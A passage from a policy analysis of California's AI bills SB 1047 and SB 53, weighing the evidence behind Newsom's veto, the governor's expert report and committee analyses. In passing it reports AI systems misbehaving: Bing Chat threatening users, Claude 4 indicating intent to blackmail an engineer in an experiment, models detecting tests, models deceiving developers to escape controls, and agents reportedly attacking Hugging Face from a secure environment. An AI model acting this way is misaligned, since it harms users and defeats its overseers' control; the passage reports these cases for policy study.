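In June, a San Diego weather-forecasting company appeared as an example of a small business at risk. Its representative admitted that the bill would not cover the company's current model, but could imagine the company spending $100 million on training one day. The more immediate fear was that small firms build on large models and would suffer if a developer withdrew or delayed one. Daylami, the lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce, warned that companies might develop AI in neighbouring states instead. Wiener replied that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they trained their models. The Chamber had also argued in April that the federal government was already dealing with the issue (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener responded by citing Congress's record on privacy and social media.

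No opponent at the three hearings estimated what compliance would cost. The only estimate came from Painter, whose organisation took no position on the bill. He told Irwin that safety tests of current models took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million. That was a single-digit percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run. Painter had experience running such tests, which makes his estimate some of the best evidence in the hearings, but it covers only the tests. Security measures, audits and insurance against lawsuits would have added to the cost. Painter also noted that testing methods were still emerging, which lends some support to Meta's complaint about missing standards.

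In July, Assemblymember Joe Patterson, the privacy committee's Republican vice-chair, said that testing the models was a good idea but that the penalties seemed heavy for something the state was "not testing yet". He also asked whether Newsom would support the bill. Wiener said he could not speak for the governor and reminded the committee that the Legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century.

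## The veto of SB 1047 and the demand for empirical evidence

Newsom answered Patterson's question when he vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that California could regulate the dangers of AI on its own, but only on the basis of "empirical evidence and science". Opponents at the hearings had called the dangers hypothetical, though they spent more time on cost, timing and open models. A member of Congress from Newsom's own party made the fullest demand for scientific evidence.

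### Lofgren's letter

Zoe Lofgren, a California representative and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener about the bill on August 7. She argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill tied developers' liability to standards and evaluations that did not yet exist. She also saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties or create weapons, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

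Lofgren's letter has four footnotes. One cites a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the societal impact of open models to support her point that evidence of mass casualties was lacking, although SB 1047 covered closed models too. Another cites a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. A third gives background on the research behind today's language models. The last cites a news story about Meta's decision to withhold a model from Europe, to support her prediction that companies would do the same in California. She gave no source for the harms she considered well established.

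Lofgren's claim about testing methods weakens her claim about evidence. If nobody has a reliable test of whether a model could help cause mass casualties, a shortage of evidence that models can do so is a poor guide to the danger. The claim about methods is the stronger objection, because a developer cannot confidently meet a legal standard that no one has written, and METR's Chris Painter had told legislators that testing methods were still emerging. But that objection applies to the bill's liability rules and its ban on dangerous releases, and much less to its duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Lofgren supported the whistleblower provisions, yet asked the Legislature to put the whole bill aside for further study.

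Lofgren and other members of Congress from California later made the same case to Newsom in an open letter, which Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. At least one of her phrases, "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", also appears in the veto message. The match suggests, but does not prove, that the governor's office had read her letter closely.

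### The veto message, claim by claim

Newsom's message runs to little more than a page. It names no experiment, incident, survey or scientific paper.

| Newsom's claim | Evidence he gave for it |
|---|---|
| California leads the AI industry | 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in the state (no source) |
| The bill could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models may prove as dangerous as large ones or more so | None |
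| The bill ignores where a system is used and burdens even basic functions | None beyond his description of the bill |
| The state cannot wait for a major catastrophe | None; he said he agreed with Wiener |
| A solution should draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities | None; he did not define the term |
| California may act alone if its law rests on evidence | Unfinished work by a federal institute and state agencies; more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had just signed |

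Newsom's most important concession was that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In saying so, he rejected both the Chamber of Progress's view that the threats had no basis in reality and Lofgren's preference for further study. He also could not consistently demand proof of past harm, so he needed another kind of evidence, which the "empirical trajectory analysis" was presumably meant to provide. The phrase most naturally refers to measurements of how models' abilities have changed, projected into the future.

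Wiener had offered a rough version of such an analysis in April, when he explained the 10²⁶ threshold. He had not identified the tests behind it, so Newsom had grounds to find it inadequate. But Newsom neither mentioned the analysis nor said what a better one would contain. A legislator trying to write an acceptable bill the next year could not have learned from the veto message which measurements to collect or how steep a trend would justify a law.

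The claim about smaller models is plausible, and the Assembly's staff had conceded something close to it, but by Newsom's own standard the risk is hypothetical. The claim also doesn't support his conclusion. If a law misses some dangerous models, the obvious remedy is to widen it or add a second test, since the large models remain a concern either way.

Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored where AI systems are used is right for some harms, but not for those the bill addressed. A biased model does more damage when a bank uses it to approve loans than when a novelist uses it to name characters, so rules about discrimination should depend on the setting. But someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot, even if it isn't deployed in a high-risk setting such as a hospital or power station.

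Newsom wanted a solution informed by science and pointed to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, and to his own agencies, which were analysing threats to the state's infrastructure. Neither had results he could quote. He expected to have the evidence later, and he appointed a group of experts to help supply it.

### Wiener's reply

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from his office, Wiener called any implication that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", saying that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. He added that AI companies acknowledged real and rapidly growing risks, but cited no company document. He also complained that the governor's office had not offered its criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

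The release also quotes Hinton's endorsement and cites "a recent survey" as finding that 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority and 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The survey is probably the one by Katja Grace and colleagues, which nobody had cited in committee. It was better evidence of expert opinion than another open letter, but it entered the debate only after the veto.

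Wiener's reply did not answer the governor's objection. Newsom had asked for evidence about AI systems and their capabilities, and Wiener cited the standing of the people who worried about them. Expert judgment is legitimate evidence, particularly where measurement is difficult, but whether a bill is empirical depends on the evidence behind its claims, not on whether experts helped write it. Wiener could have argued that his bill would have required the tests whose absence Newsom regretted. He came close when he wrote that the bill had forced the big laboratories to be specific about the protections they could provide.

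### How the governor's working group defined evidence

In September 2024 Newsom asked three people to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on June 17. It takes no position on any particular bill, though Wiener drew on it for SB 53.

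Bommasani and colleagues define evidence broadly, as systematic analysis that considers both emerging science and the wider setting in which people use a technology. Their definition includes tests of current models, simulations, attempts to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with past technologies. They do not insist on randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to receive a treatment or not. Medicine can prioritise such trials because its scientific foundations are strong, but AI lacks even a rigorous science of evaluation, so a legislature that accepted only trials would have almost no evidence to consider.

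A trial can show whether novices do better on a laboratory task with a chatbot than without one, but nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe. Any claim about an event that has never happened must therefore combine measurements with reasoning about what would follow from them.

They defend that kind of reasoning by observing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The example shows that a prediction can count as evidence, but not that predictions about AI are as good. Physicists could calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, while AI researchers have no comparable theory that links a model's test scores to deaths.

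The group also did not produce the trajectory analysis that Newsom had found missing. Bommasani and colleagues adopted an international panel's finding that experts disagree on whether AI's abilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with partial evidence for all three. They did report more evidence of weapons risks and deceptive behaviour since the veto, mostly from the companies' own tests. If Newsom's standard had required an agreed forecast, no bill could have met it in 2025 either.

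They partly supported Newsom on smaller models. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that a small developer can build an influential and possibly risky model, and they advised against relying on training compute alone. But a small developer doesn't necessarily build small models. They also still thought compute might serve as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve closer scrutiny.

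### Tobacco, energy and the internet

Bommasani and colleagues give most weight to three histories, the first of which concerns tobacco. By 1954 several studies had linked smoking to disease, including one by the American Cancer Society that found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they emphasised uncertainty, and they paid for research that would prolong the argument. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous", because the companies had lobbied against stronger wording. The companies settled with the states in 1998 for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The group concludes that governments should require companies to disclose what they know, and should have outsiders verify it.

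The energy industry provides a closer parallel, because its researchers predicted harm before most of it had occurred. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' trade association, that carbon dioxide could raise temperatures and melt ice caps. ExxonMobil's scientists later projected future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company called such projections speculative. In 1980 the trade association published an optimistic booklet on fossil fuels, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. These projections were good evidence, and the people who held them had reasons to play them down.

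Delay made the early internet harder to secure, even though nobody hid anything. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and researchers were warning about computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained, and they became harder to fix as businesses built on top of them. The group's figures for the resulting damage are unreliable. It puts the annual cost to the United States at "millions of dollars" and, in the next sentence, puts consumer losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

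The histories of cigarettes, climate change and the internet support the case for disclosure better than the case for acting on weak evidence. Independent researchers had published strong evidence against cigarettes by the mid-1950s, so the lost decade was due more to lobbying than to ignorance. Climate scientists understood the physics well and had measured carbon dioxide directly. The uncertainty about the early internet is closest to the uncertainty about AI, but it is hard to say what an early security law would have required, or whether it would have stifled a network whose openness made it useful. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the internet's initial design produced enormous benefits.

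The report's choice of cases is also one-sided. Three shorter examples, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, describe rules that worked, and the three longer ones describe rules that came too late. None describes a feared harm that never appeared, so the report does not show how often early warnings turn out to be wrong, which a legislator would need to know before trusting the next one. Several people who commented on the draft objected that AI companies publish far more about their risks than tobacco or oil companies ever did. The group answered that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies, and that it remained to be seen whether they would keep their public commitments.

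### Policies that produce evidence

Bommasani and colleagues' main practical idea was to use law to fill gaps in what governments know. They first proposed that developers disclose more about how they acquire training data, manage risk, protect their models from theft, and test before release, and about how people use the models. They relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they made public. The average score was 47% for information on risks, 31% for measures to reduce them, and 15% for effects on society.

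Disclosure can reveal only what a developer has found, so the group also called for outside testing. Independent researchers are numerous, come from many backgrounds, and do not depend on the developer for their income. But companies' terms of service often forbid the probing this research requires, and a researcher who exposes a flaw may lose access to the model. The group favoured a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for people who test models in good faith, like that given to security researchers.

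The third proposal was incident reporting, modeled on the systems that collect reports of aviation hazards and vaccine reactions. A legislature would have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must file one, and who may read it. Bommasani and colleagues would begin with a narrow list of harms, make reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and revise the list as reports came in. They concede that people under-report even when the law requires them to report, and that the federal cybersecurity agency expected a comparable system to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

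The proposals complement one another, since outside testing looks for dangers in advance and incident reports catch what the tests missed. One of the group's suggestions would let developers skip some compulsory reporting if they had tested thoroughly before release and published a summary. This is a mistake, because those reports could show that the tests were wrong. Incident reports are a poor guide to catastrophes, since the first report of a pandemic comes too late to prevent it. They are more useful for near misses, such as a model that evades its safeguards without doing much damage.

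Bommasani and colleagues explain how a legislature can learn more, but they do not say how strong the evidence must be to justify restrictions. They name no test result that would justify stopping a release and no number of incidents that should lead to stricter rules.

### Whether proof should come before regulation

Others shared Lofgren and Newsom's view that policy should follow demonstrated risk. Seventeen researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), which Casper and colleagues quote, that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should first understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash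 Kapoor, objected to estimates of the probability of disaster because there are no past data to check them against.

The case for requiring empirical evidence before regulating is strongest when a rule is burdensome or hard to reverse, and people can accept it without believing that AI is safe. A ban on releasing a model deprives people of its benefits immediately, while the ban's own benefit depends on a guess. Rules can also focus attention on the wrong danger, and an agency set up to enforce them seldom closes when the danger recedes.

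The demand for empirical evidence is weaker as a general rule, because people disagree about what has been demonstrated. Lofgren considered AI discrimination, the best-studied harm in the field, amply proved. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford whom Casper and colleagues also quote, denied that there was "massive evidence" of it and called laws on the subject a solution in search of a problem.

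Casper and colleagues reply that strict demands for evidence can prevent people from gathering it. They begin with biases in what researchers already know. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the fault but never published an account of the technical and institutional choices behind it, so outside researchers lost the chance to learn from the failure. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model to stop making openly hostile remarks about a group, and tests will confirm the improvement, while subtler prejudices remain in the associations the model draws. Finally, technology companies fund much of the research and do a good deal of it themselves.

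Casper and colleagues then describe how industries called for more research to postpone regulation in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They print three quotations with the subject removed and invite the reader to guess the speakers. The quotations come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, Fred Singer arguing against climate action in 1990, and the letter that Lofgren and other representatives sent to Newsom. They also cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful missions encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings before it exploded in 1986.

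The comparison of quotations is clever but proves little, because people who want delay and people who honestly lack evidence often ask for more of it in the same words. Tobacco and Challenger are also imperfect examples, because those in charge disregarded the warnings they had, and a stricter respect for evidence would have helped. The ozone layer and global warming suit the argument better, since scientists predicted the damage before anyone could detect it, then looked for it because of those predictions. The argument from bias also applies in more than one direction. A company may protect its sales by hiding a failure, but it may also exaggerate a model's powers to impress investors, and a safety researcher may find an alarming result easier to publish than a dull one.

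Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on a food ingredient does. "Process" regulation governs how developers work and what they must document, as a nutrition labeling rule does. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they argue that it makes process regulation more urgent, because the required documents will improve that understanding. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, risk assessments, reports on security and shutdown procedures, and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part, while the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

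SB 1047 contained both process rules and substantive ones. Its audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections were process rules, and the uncertainty Newsom described was a reason to adopt them. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was substantive, and his demand for better evidence was a reasonable objection to it. Newsom had to sign or veto the bill as a whole, but his veto message does not distinguish between the two kinds of rule.

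The line between requiring information and requiring safeguards is less clear in practice. Documenting whether a model has a shutdown procedure takes little work, whereas SB 1047 required the procedure itself. But an outside audit can delay a release by weeks. Casper and colleagues say the burden is usually light and that large developers have already promised to do much of the work. They defend compute thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that a badly placed threshold for registration would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork. That is convincing for registration but less so for the more demanding requirements on their list. They also respond to the fear that information will lead to stricter laws later, saying that it should if it persuades legislators.

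The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani was the first author of the 2024 article and a lead writer of the governor's report, and Li and three other Stanford and Berkeley researchers contributed to both. Ion Stoica, who had testified against SB 1047, also co-wrote the article. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the article's seventeen authors, including Li and Stoica, had commercial ties that it did not list. That is a fair reason to read the article with care, but by June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues were recommending disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting, much as their critics had in February. The remaining serious disagreement is over restrictions.

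### The evidence dilemma

Bommasani and colleagues took their account of the problem from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. The report argued that because AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, policymakers will often have to decide before much scientific evidence exists. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait, a sudden leap in abilities could leave society unprepared or make the danger impossible to contain. The report called this choice an "evidence dilemma". In the SB 1047 debate, Scharre had warned about the danger of waiting, but the report gave both risks equal weight.

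Acting early is worthwhile if *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the harm arrives before better evidence does, *D* is the damage that early action would prevent, and *C* is the cost of acting now. With invented figures of $100 million for *C* and $100 billion for *D*, a probability above one in a thousand would be enough. Nobody in the SB 1047 debate had a well-supported value for *p*, and *D* falls to zero if the rule does not work. Until someone supplies estimates, the argument supports neither side. It does support inexpensive measures that improve the estimates, which is also a reason to adopt process rules.

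The experts mentioned two ways to ease the dilemma. One is an early-warning system, in which new evidence of risk triggers safeguards agreed in advance. The other is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, which puts the burden of proof on them rather than on whoever suspects a danger.

The editors of the International AI Safety Report added two shorter updates, on October 15 and November 25, 2025, because the field was moving too fast for an annual publication, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), still describes the dilemma but adds that early measures may be "even harmful", as well as ineffective or unnecessary. It also reports that the evidence for some risks, including harms from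 AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity, has become robust. Evidence for risks that depend on future abilities still comes from modelling, theory and laboratory studies.

Bengio and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that waiting will resolve the uncertainty about risk. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release fail to predict how a model behaves in use. In one study, models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. These problems affect both those who want risk demonstrated before legislating, since that may never happen, and those who want the law to require more tests. New disclosure and incident-reporting rules are meant to produce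 evidence, but in the experts' view they are too recent for anyone to know how useful they are.

In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel restated the dilemma, warning that governments might get conclusive evidence only when it was too late to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs that panel too, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. The evidence had changed more than the argument. That month OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face from inside a supposedly secure environment, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. Lofgren could reasonably have called such an attack hypothetical in 2024, but the mass casualties she doubted had still not occurred.

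## California's SB 53, 2025

Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, mostly requires developers to disclose how they handle the risks that SB 1047 would have required them to control. The state Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 on May 28, three weeks before Bommasani and colleagues published their final report for the governor. The disclosure duties were added later, in the Assembly, so the unanimous vote doesn't show what senators thought of them. The Assembly passed the finished bill by 45 votes to 7 on September 12, according to the Senate's floor analysis, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

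### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. When releasing such a model, the developer must publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

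Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models, adds safeguards, uses outside evaluators and prevents theft. Its release reports must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally.

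| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if an unreasonable risk remained | No ban; the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 (from 2028 in the June draft) | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
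| Maximum penalty | 10% of a model's development cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards instead of setting a safety standard. A developer may change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own rules. In the terms Casper and colleagues used, this is almost entirely process regulation, which needs less proof of danger than a ban does.

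### "Speculative and remote"

Seven weeks before SB 53's July hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote a background paper for an informational hearing, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025). They compared frontier models with the simpler programs that score job applicants, tenants and patients. They could cite many documented failures of the simpler programs. A tool for predicting sepsis, used in hundreds of American hospitals, had missed two-thirds of cases. Toronto had relied on a program to predict unsafe water at its beaches, and the beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe.

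The staff had no comparable record of catastrophes caused by frontier models. They called the risks "speculative and remote" for the moment but warned that the consequences might be catastrophic or even existential.

By July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had dropped the word "remote" and wrote that frontier models posed "serious catastrophic risks", though they still described some of those risks as more speculative than harms such as deepfakes. The evidence had hardly changed, since the staff had copied their May account of the risks almost word for word and added one experiment, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 resorted to blackmail. A risk can be both remote and serious, so the two descriptions are compatible, but the later one gave legislators less sense of how unlikely the staff had thought a catastrophe was.

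### Counting the evidence

The count below covers the ten pages of the July analysis where the staff described the risks of frontier models (pages 12 to 17) and explained most of their proposed amendments (pages 25 to 28). As before, each separate claim with support is one item, and a source counts again only if it supports a new claim. The count omits one sourced fact, that social media companies were investing in "AI friends", because it fits none of the nine classes.

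The last column combines the April and June 2024 analyses of SB 1047 because the same committee's staff copied much of the Senate's work in June. It includes METR's judgment about systems more capable than GPT-4 as an expert statement.

| Class | July 2025, risks | July 2025, amendments | 2024, both analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | 11 | 0 | 1, without results |
| Incident | 2 | 0 | 0 |
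| Expert statement | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Expert survey or opinion poll | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Analogy | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Developer disclosure | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Economic figure | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Example of another law | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 9 | 19 |

The largest change is in model tests, which rose from one of 19 items in 2024 to 11 of 38 in 2025. Expert statements remained at about a third of the total. The 2024 column also includes evidence from supporters' and opponents' letters, which the 2025 columns leave out, so the table probably understates the change. Another reader might count two general summaries from the International AI Safety Report, on AI agents and on cyberattacks, as tests instead of expert statements. That would make 13 tests and 11 expert statements in 2025, a greater contrast with 2024.

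Only five of the eleven tests examined general-purpose models on dangers that SB 53 covers. Two others measured general ability (GPT-4 on the bar exam and OpenAI's o3 in programming and science). Two more concerned persuasion and flattery, which SB 53 does not address. The last two concerned weapons or loss of control, but one used a drug-design program and the other a system that played a boat-racing game. Both incidents, the imitation of Biden's voice and the secret experiment on Reddit users, also concerned persuasion.

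The staff made two sourcing mistakes in the May paper and repeated both in September. They wrote that chatbots make up half of all internet activity, citing a *Forbes* article whose headline refers to "bots", a much wider category of automated programs. They also wrote that a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt hospitals and banks, citing pages 123 to 126 of the previous source. That source is the one-sentence statement on extinction, and they presumably meant the International AI Safety Report.

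In May, the staff cited a survey of more than 1,800 companies by KPMG, an accounting firm, in which 91% of business leaders considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use. The staff cited no survey in July. KPMG's survey was about AI in financial reporting, so it would have been weak support for auditing frontier developers.

### Forecasts from company leaders

All four forecasts in the risk pages are about how fast AI will advance. The staff reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in September 2024 that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks, could be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then would be March 2030, and three thousand would be late 2032. The staff also cited a web page of executives' predictions to report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought it might be sooner.

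In the same footnote, the staff referred readers to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and surpasses humans within a few years. The staff did not describe the scenario or assess its assumptions. They listed the AI Futures Project, which produced it, among the bill's supporters.

The staff gave half a sentence to experts who doubted that the forecast milestones were imminent or even attainable, citing a *New York Times* article headlined "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". Executives know their own systems well, but they also have reason to promise investors rapid progress, so the doubters deserved more space.

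The fourth forecast was the most relevant to the bill. The International AI Safety Report projected that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute by 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. In 2024 the staff had estimated that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. A hundredfold increase would take the largest models to ten times the threshold, and many less advanced models might then cross it too. The staff did not draw this conclusion, and they did not use any of the four forecasts to justify a particular provision.

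### Where evidence changed the bill

When SB 53 reached the committee in July, it required developers to describe their tests and safeguards. The staff thought these descriptions might not reveal enough about what the models could do. To show what was missing, they quoted Google's early warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyberattack capabilities and OpenAI's warning that its models were close to its high-risk threshold for biological threats.

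The staff observed that both companies had judged their models against thresholds, and that outside experts could check a developer's claims by testing its models against the same thresholds. Wiener agreed to require developers to publish their thresholds and the results of tests against them. Developers would also have had to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities or catastrophic risk.

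This is the clearest case of instrumental use in the SB 53 record. But the staff relied more on the form of the warnings than on their alarming content, and the amendment would have made as much sense if both models had been far from dangerous. The warnings showed that thresholds were practical and informative, but not that disclosure had to be compulsory, since Google and OpenAI had published them voluntarily. The staff had taken both quotations from Bommasani and colleagues' report.

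The staff also cited that report to justify a second amendment. Bommasani and colleagues had criticised training compute as a measure of risk, so the staff proposed that the bill apply only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal for transparency rules. The amendment spared startups, which was a reasonable aim, but Bommasani and colleagues had called general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics "generally undesirable", because small companies can build influential and risky models.

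The third amendment required annual independent audits from 2030. The staff cited the history of the energy industry, where they thought outside checks could have changed the course of the climate crisis, and compared unaudited developers to students who grade their own exams. They acknowledged that commenters on the draft report had called AI auditing immature and lacking in standards, but answered that a four-year delay would give the market time to develop and that a legal requirement would help create it.

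The staff gave less justification for other amendments. The same package lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 to 50, and the staff gave no reason for the change.

### The opponents' case

The trade group Chamber of Progress again called the dangers hypothetical. It argued that developers would have to plan for speculative misuse instead of "actual, demonstrable harms", and that published safety reports could expose weaknesses to attackers. It also criticized SB 53 for using a $100 million training-cost threshold, although the version before the committee did not contain one.

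A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued against the bill by quoting the governor's experts, who had advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk. The coalition had a point, because the July definition of a dangerous capability included helping with a cyberattack, which ordinary software can already do.

In the same analysis, the staff asked whether there was "an evidentiary basis" for believing that frontier models could cause such harms. They answered that a search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine the information and guide the person through making one. The difference is plausible, but they cited no study that measured it. The case for the bill depended on marginal risk, so the lack of such a study mattered more than any of the missing forecasts or surveys.

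The coalition also objected that a law aimed at large developers would miss "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", and like the governor's experts, it cited DeepSeek. This was a change from 2024, when the Chamber of Progress had said the threats had no basis in reality. After calling the risks of small models very real, the coalition could hardly dismiss those of large models as fiction. It proposed a definition based on what a model can do, which would have required tests that the bill's supporters also wanted.

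No opponent put a figure on the "substantial compliance costs" that the coalition feared. The only cost estimates were for the state. The Senate's floor analysis gives about $2 million a year for the Department of Justice and $2.5 million to plan CalCompute. Part of the Department of Justice's estimate covered handling incident reports, a task that the September amendments gave to the Office of Emergency Services.

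### What had gone by September

The committee approved the amended bill 10–0 in July. The bill was considerably weaker when it returned on September 11. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes were meant to address "opposition concerns", and several closely match requests the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition made in July.

| In July | By September | The coalition's request in July |
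|---|---|---|
| Independent audits every year from 2030 | No audits | None on audits |
| Attorney General may redefine which developers the law covers | Department of Technology advises the Legislature | Limits on the Attorney General's authority |
| Contractors have whistleblower protection | Only employees who work on safety risks have it | No protection for contractors as employees |
| "Dangerous capability" is a separate term | The definition of catastrophic risk absorbs it and excludes publicly available information | Simpler terms and a focus on marginal risk |
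| Developers must report any theft of a model's weights | They must report it only if it leads to death or injury | Fewer vague triggers for reports |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Under the September text, a developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone is hurt, so the legislature gave up reports that might come in time to prevent harm.

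The staff cited no test, incident or study for any of these cuts. The exclusion of publicly available information is the best justified, because it follows the experts' advice on marginal risk. The removal of audits is the least justified. The staff noted that the audits had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation, and they did not answer their own July argument for them. The 2030 start date had already addressed any shortage of auditors. The coalition's printed letters contain no argument against the audits either. The first discusses the bill as it stood before the staff proposed them, and the second came after their removal.

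The governor's office helped shape the changes. At the September hearing, Wiener said he had worked "intensively" with interested groups and the administration, according to CalMatters' transcript. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the final amendments brought the bill closer to the experts' recommendations. That was true of some amendments but not of those on audits. After the signing, Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", as quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

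The final text kept a weaker form of the provision that Google's and OpenAI's warnings had prompted. Large developers must still explain in their frameworks how they define and assess thresholds, and summarise the results of their risk assessments. But the final text dropped the July version's explicit requirements to state whether a model had reached a threshold and to report the first crossing as a critical safety incident.

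One new duty did come directly from the kind of behaviour seen in the cited experiments. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. But the duty excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, so a developer could repeat some of the experiments that the staff found most troubling and not have to report the same result. *What They Are Saying*, a press release that Senator Scott Wiener's office issued after the bill passed, gives an example of reportable deception in which a model lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards against helping to build a bioweapon are working.

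### What Wiener told the committee

The September analysis still described the experiments, with a correction. In July the staff had written that Claude 4 "blackmailed" an engineer, and they now wrote that it "indicated an intent to blackmail" one. But the analysis no longer included Google's and OpenAI's warnings, which the staff had quoted to justify the threshold amendment.

Wiener could have cited those documents as evidence when he listed the worst scenarios for Diane Dixon and said they had "come out from the labs". Google's warning would have supported his point about cyberattacks, and OpenAI's would have supported his point about biological weapons. Neither company mentioned nuclear weapons in the passages the staff quoted. Wiener also said that models had tried to get children to commit suicide, the only harm on his list that he described as having already happened. He conceded that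 such cases might fall outside the bill, and they were largely irrelevant to it.

Dixon did not ask which companies had raised the concerns or what they had found. She also asked whether the bill would stifle innovation and whether dangerous people at companies with less than $500 million in revenue would escape it. Wiener answered, without citing evidence, that a disaster would produce a harsher reaction against AI than his bill would, and that smaller companies would still have some duties.

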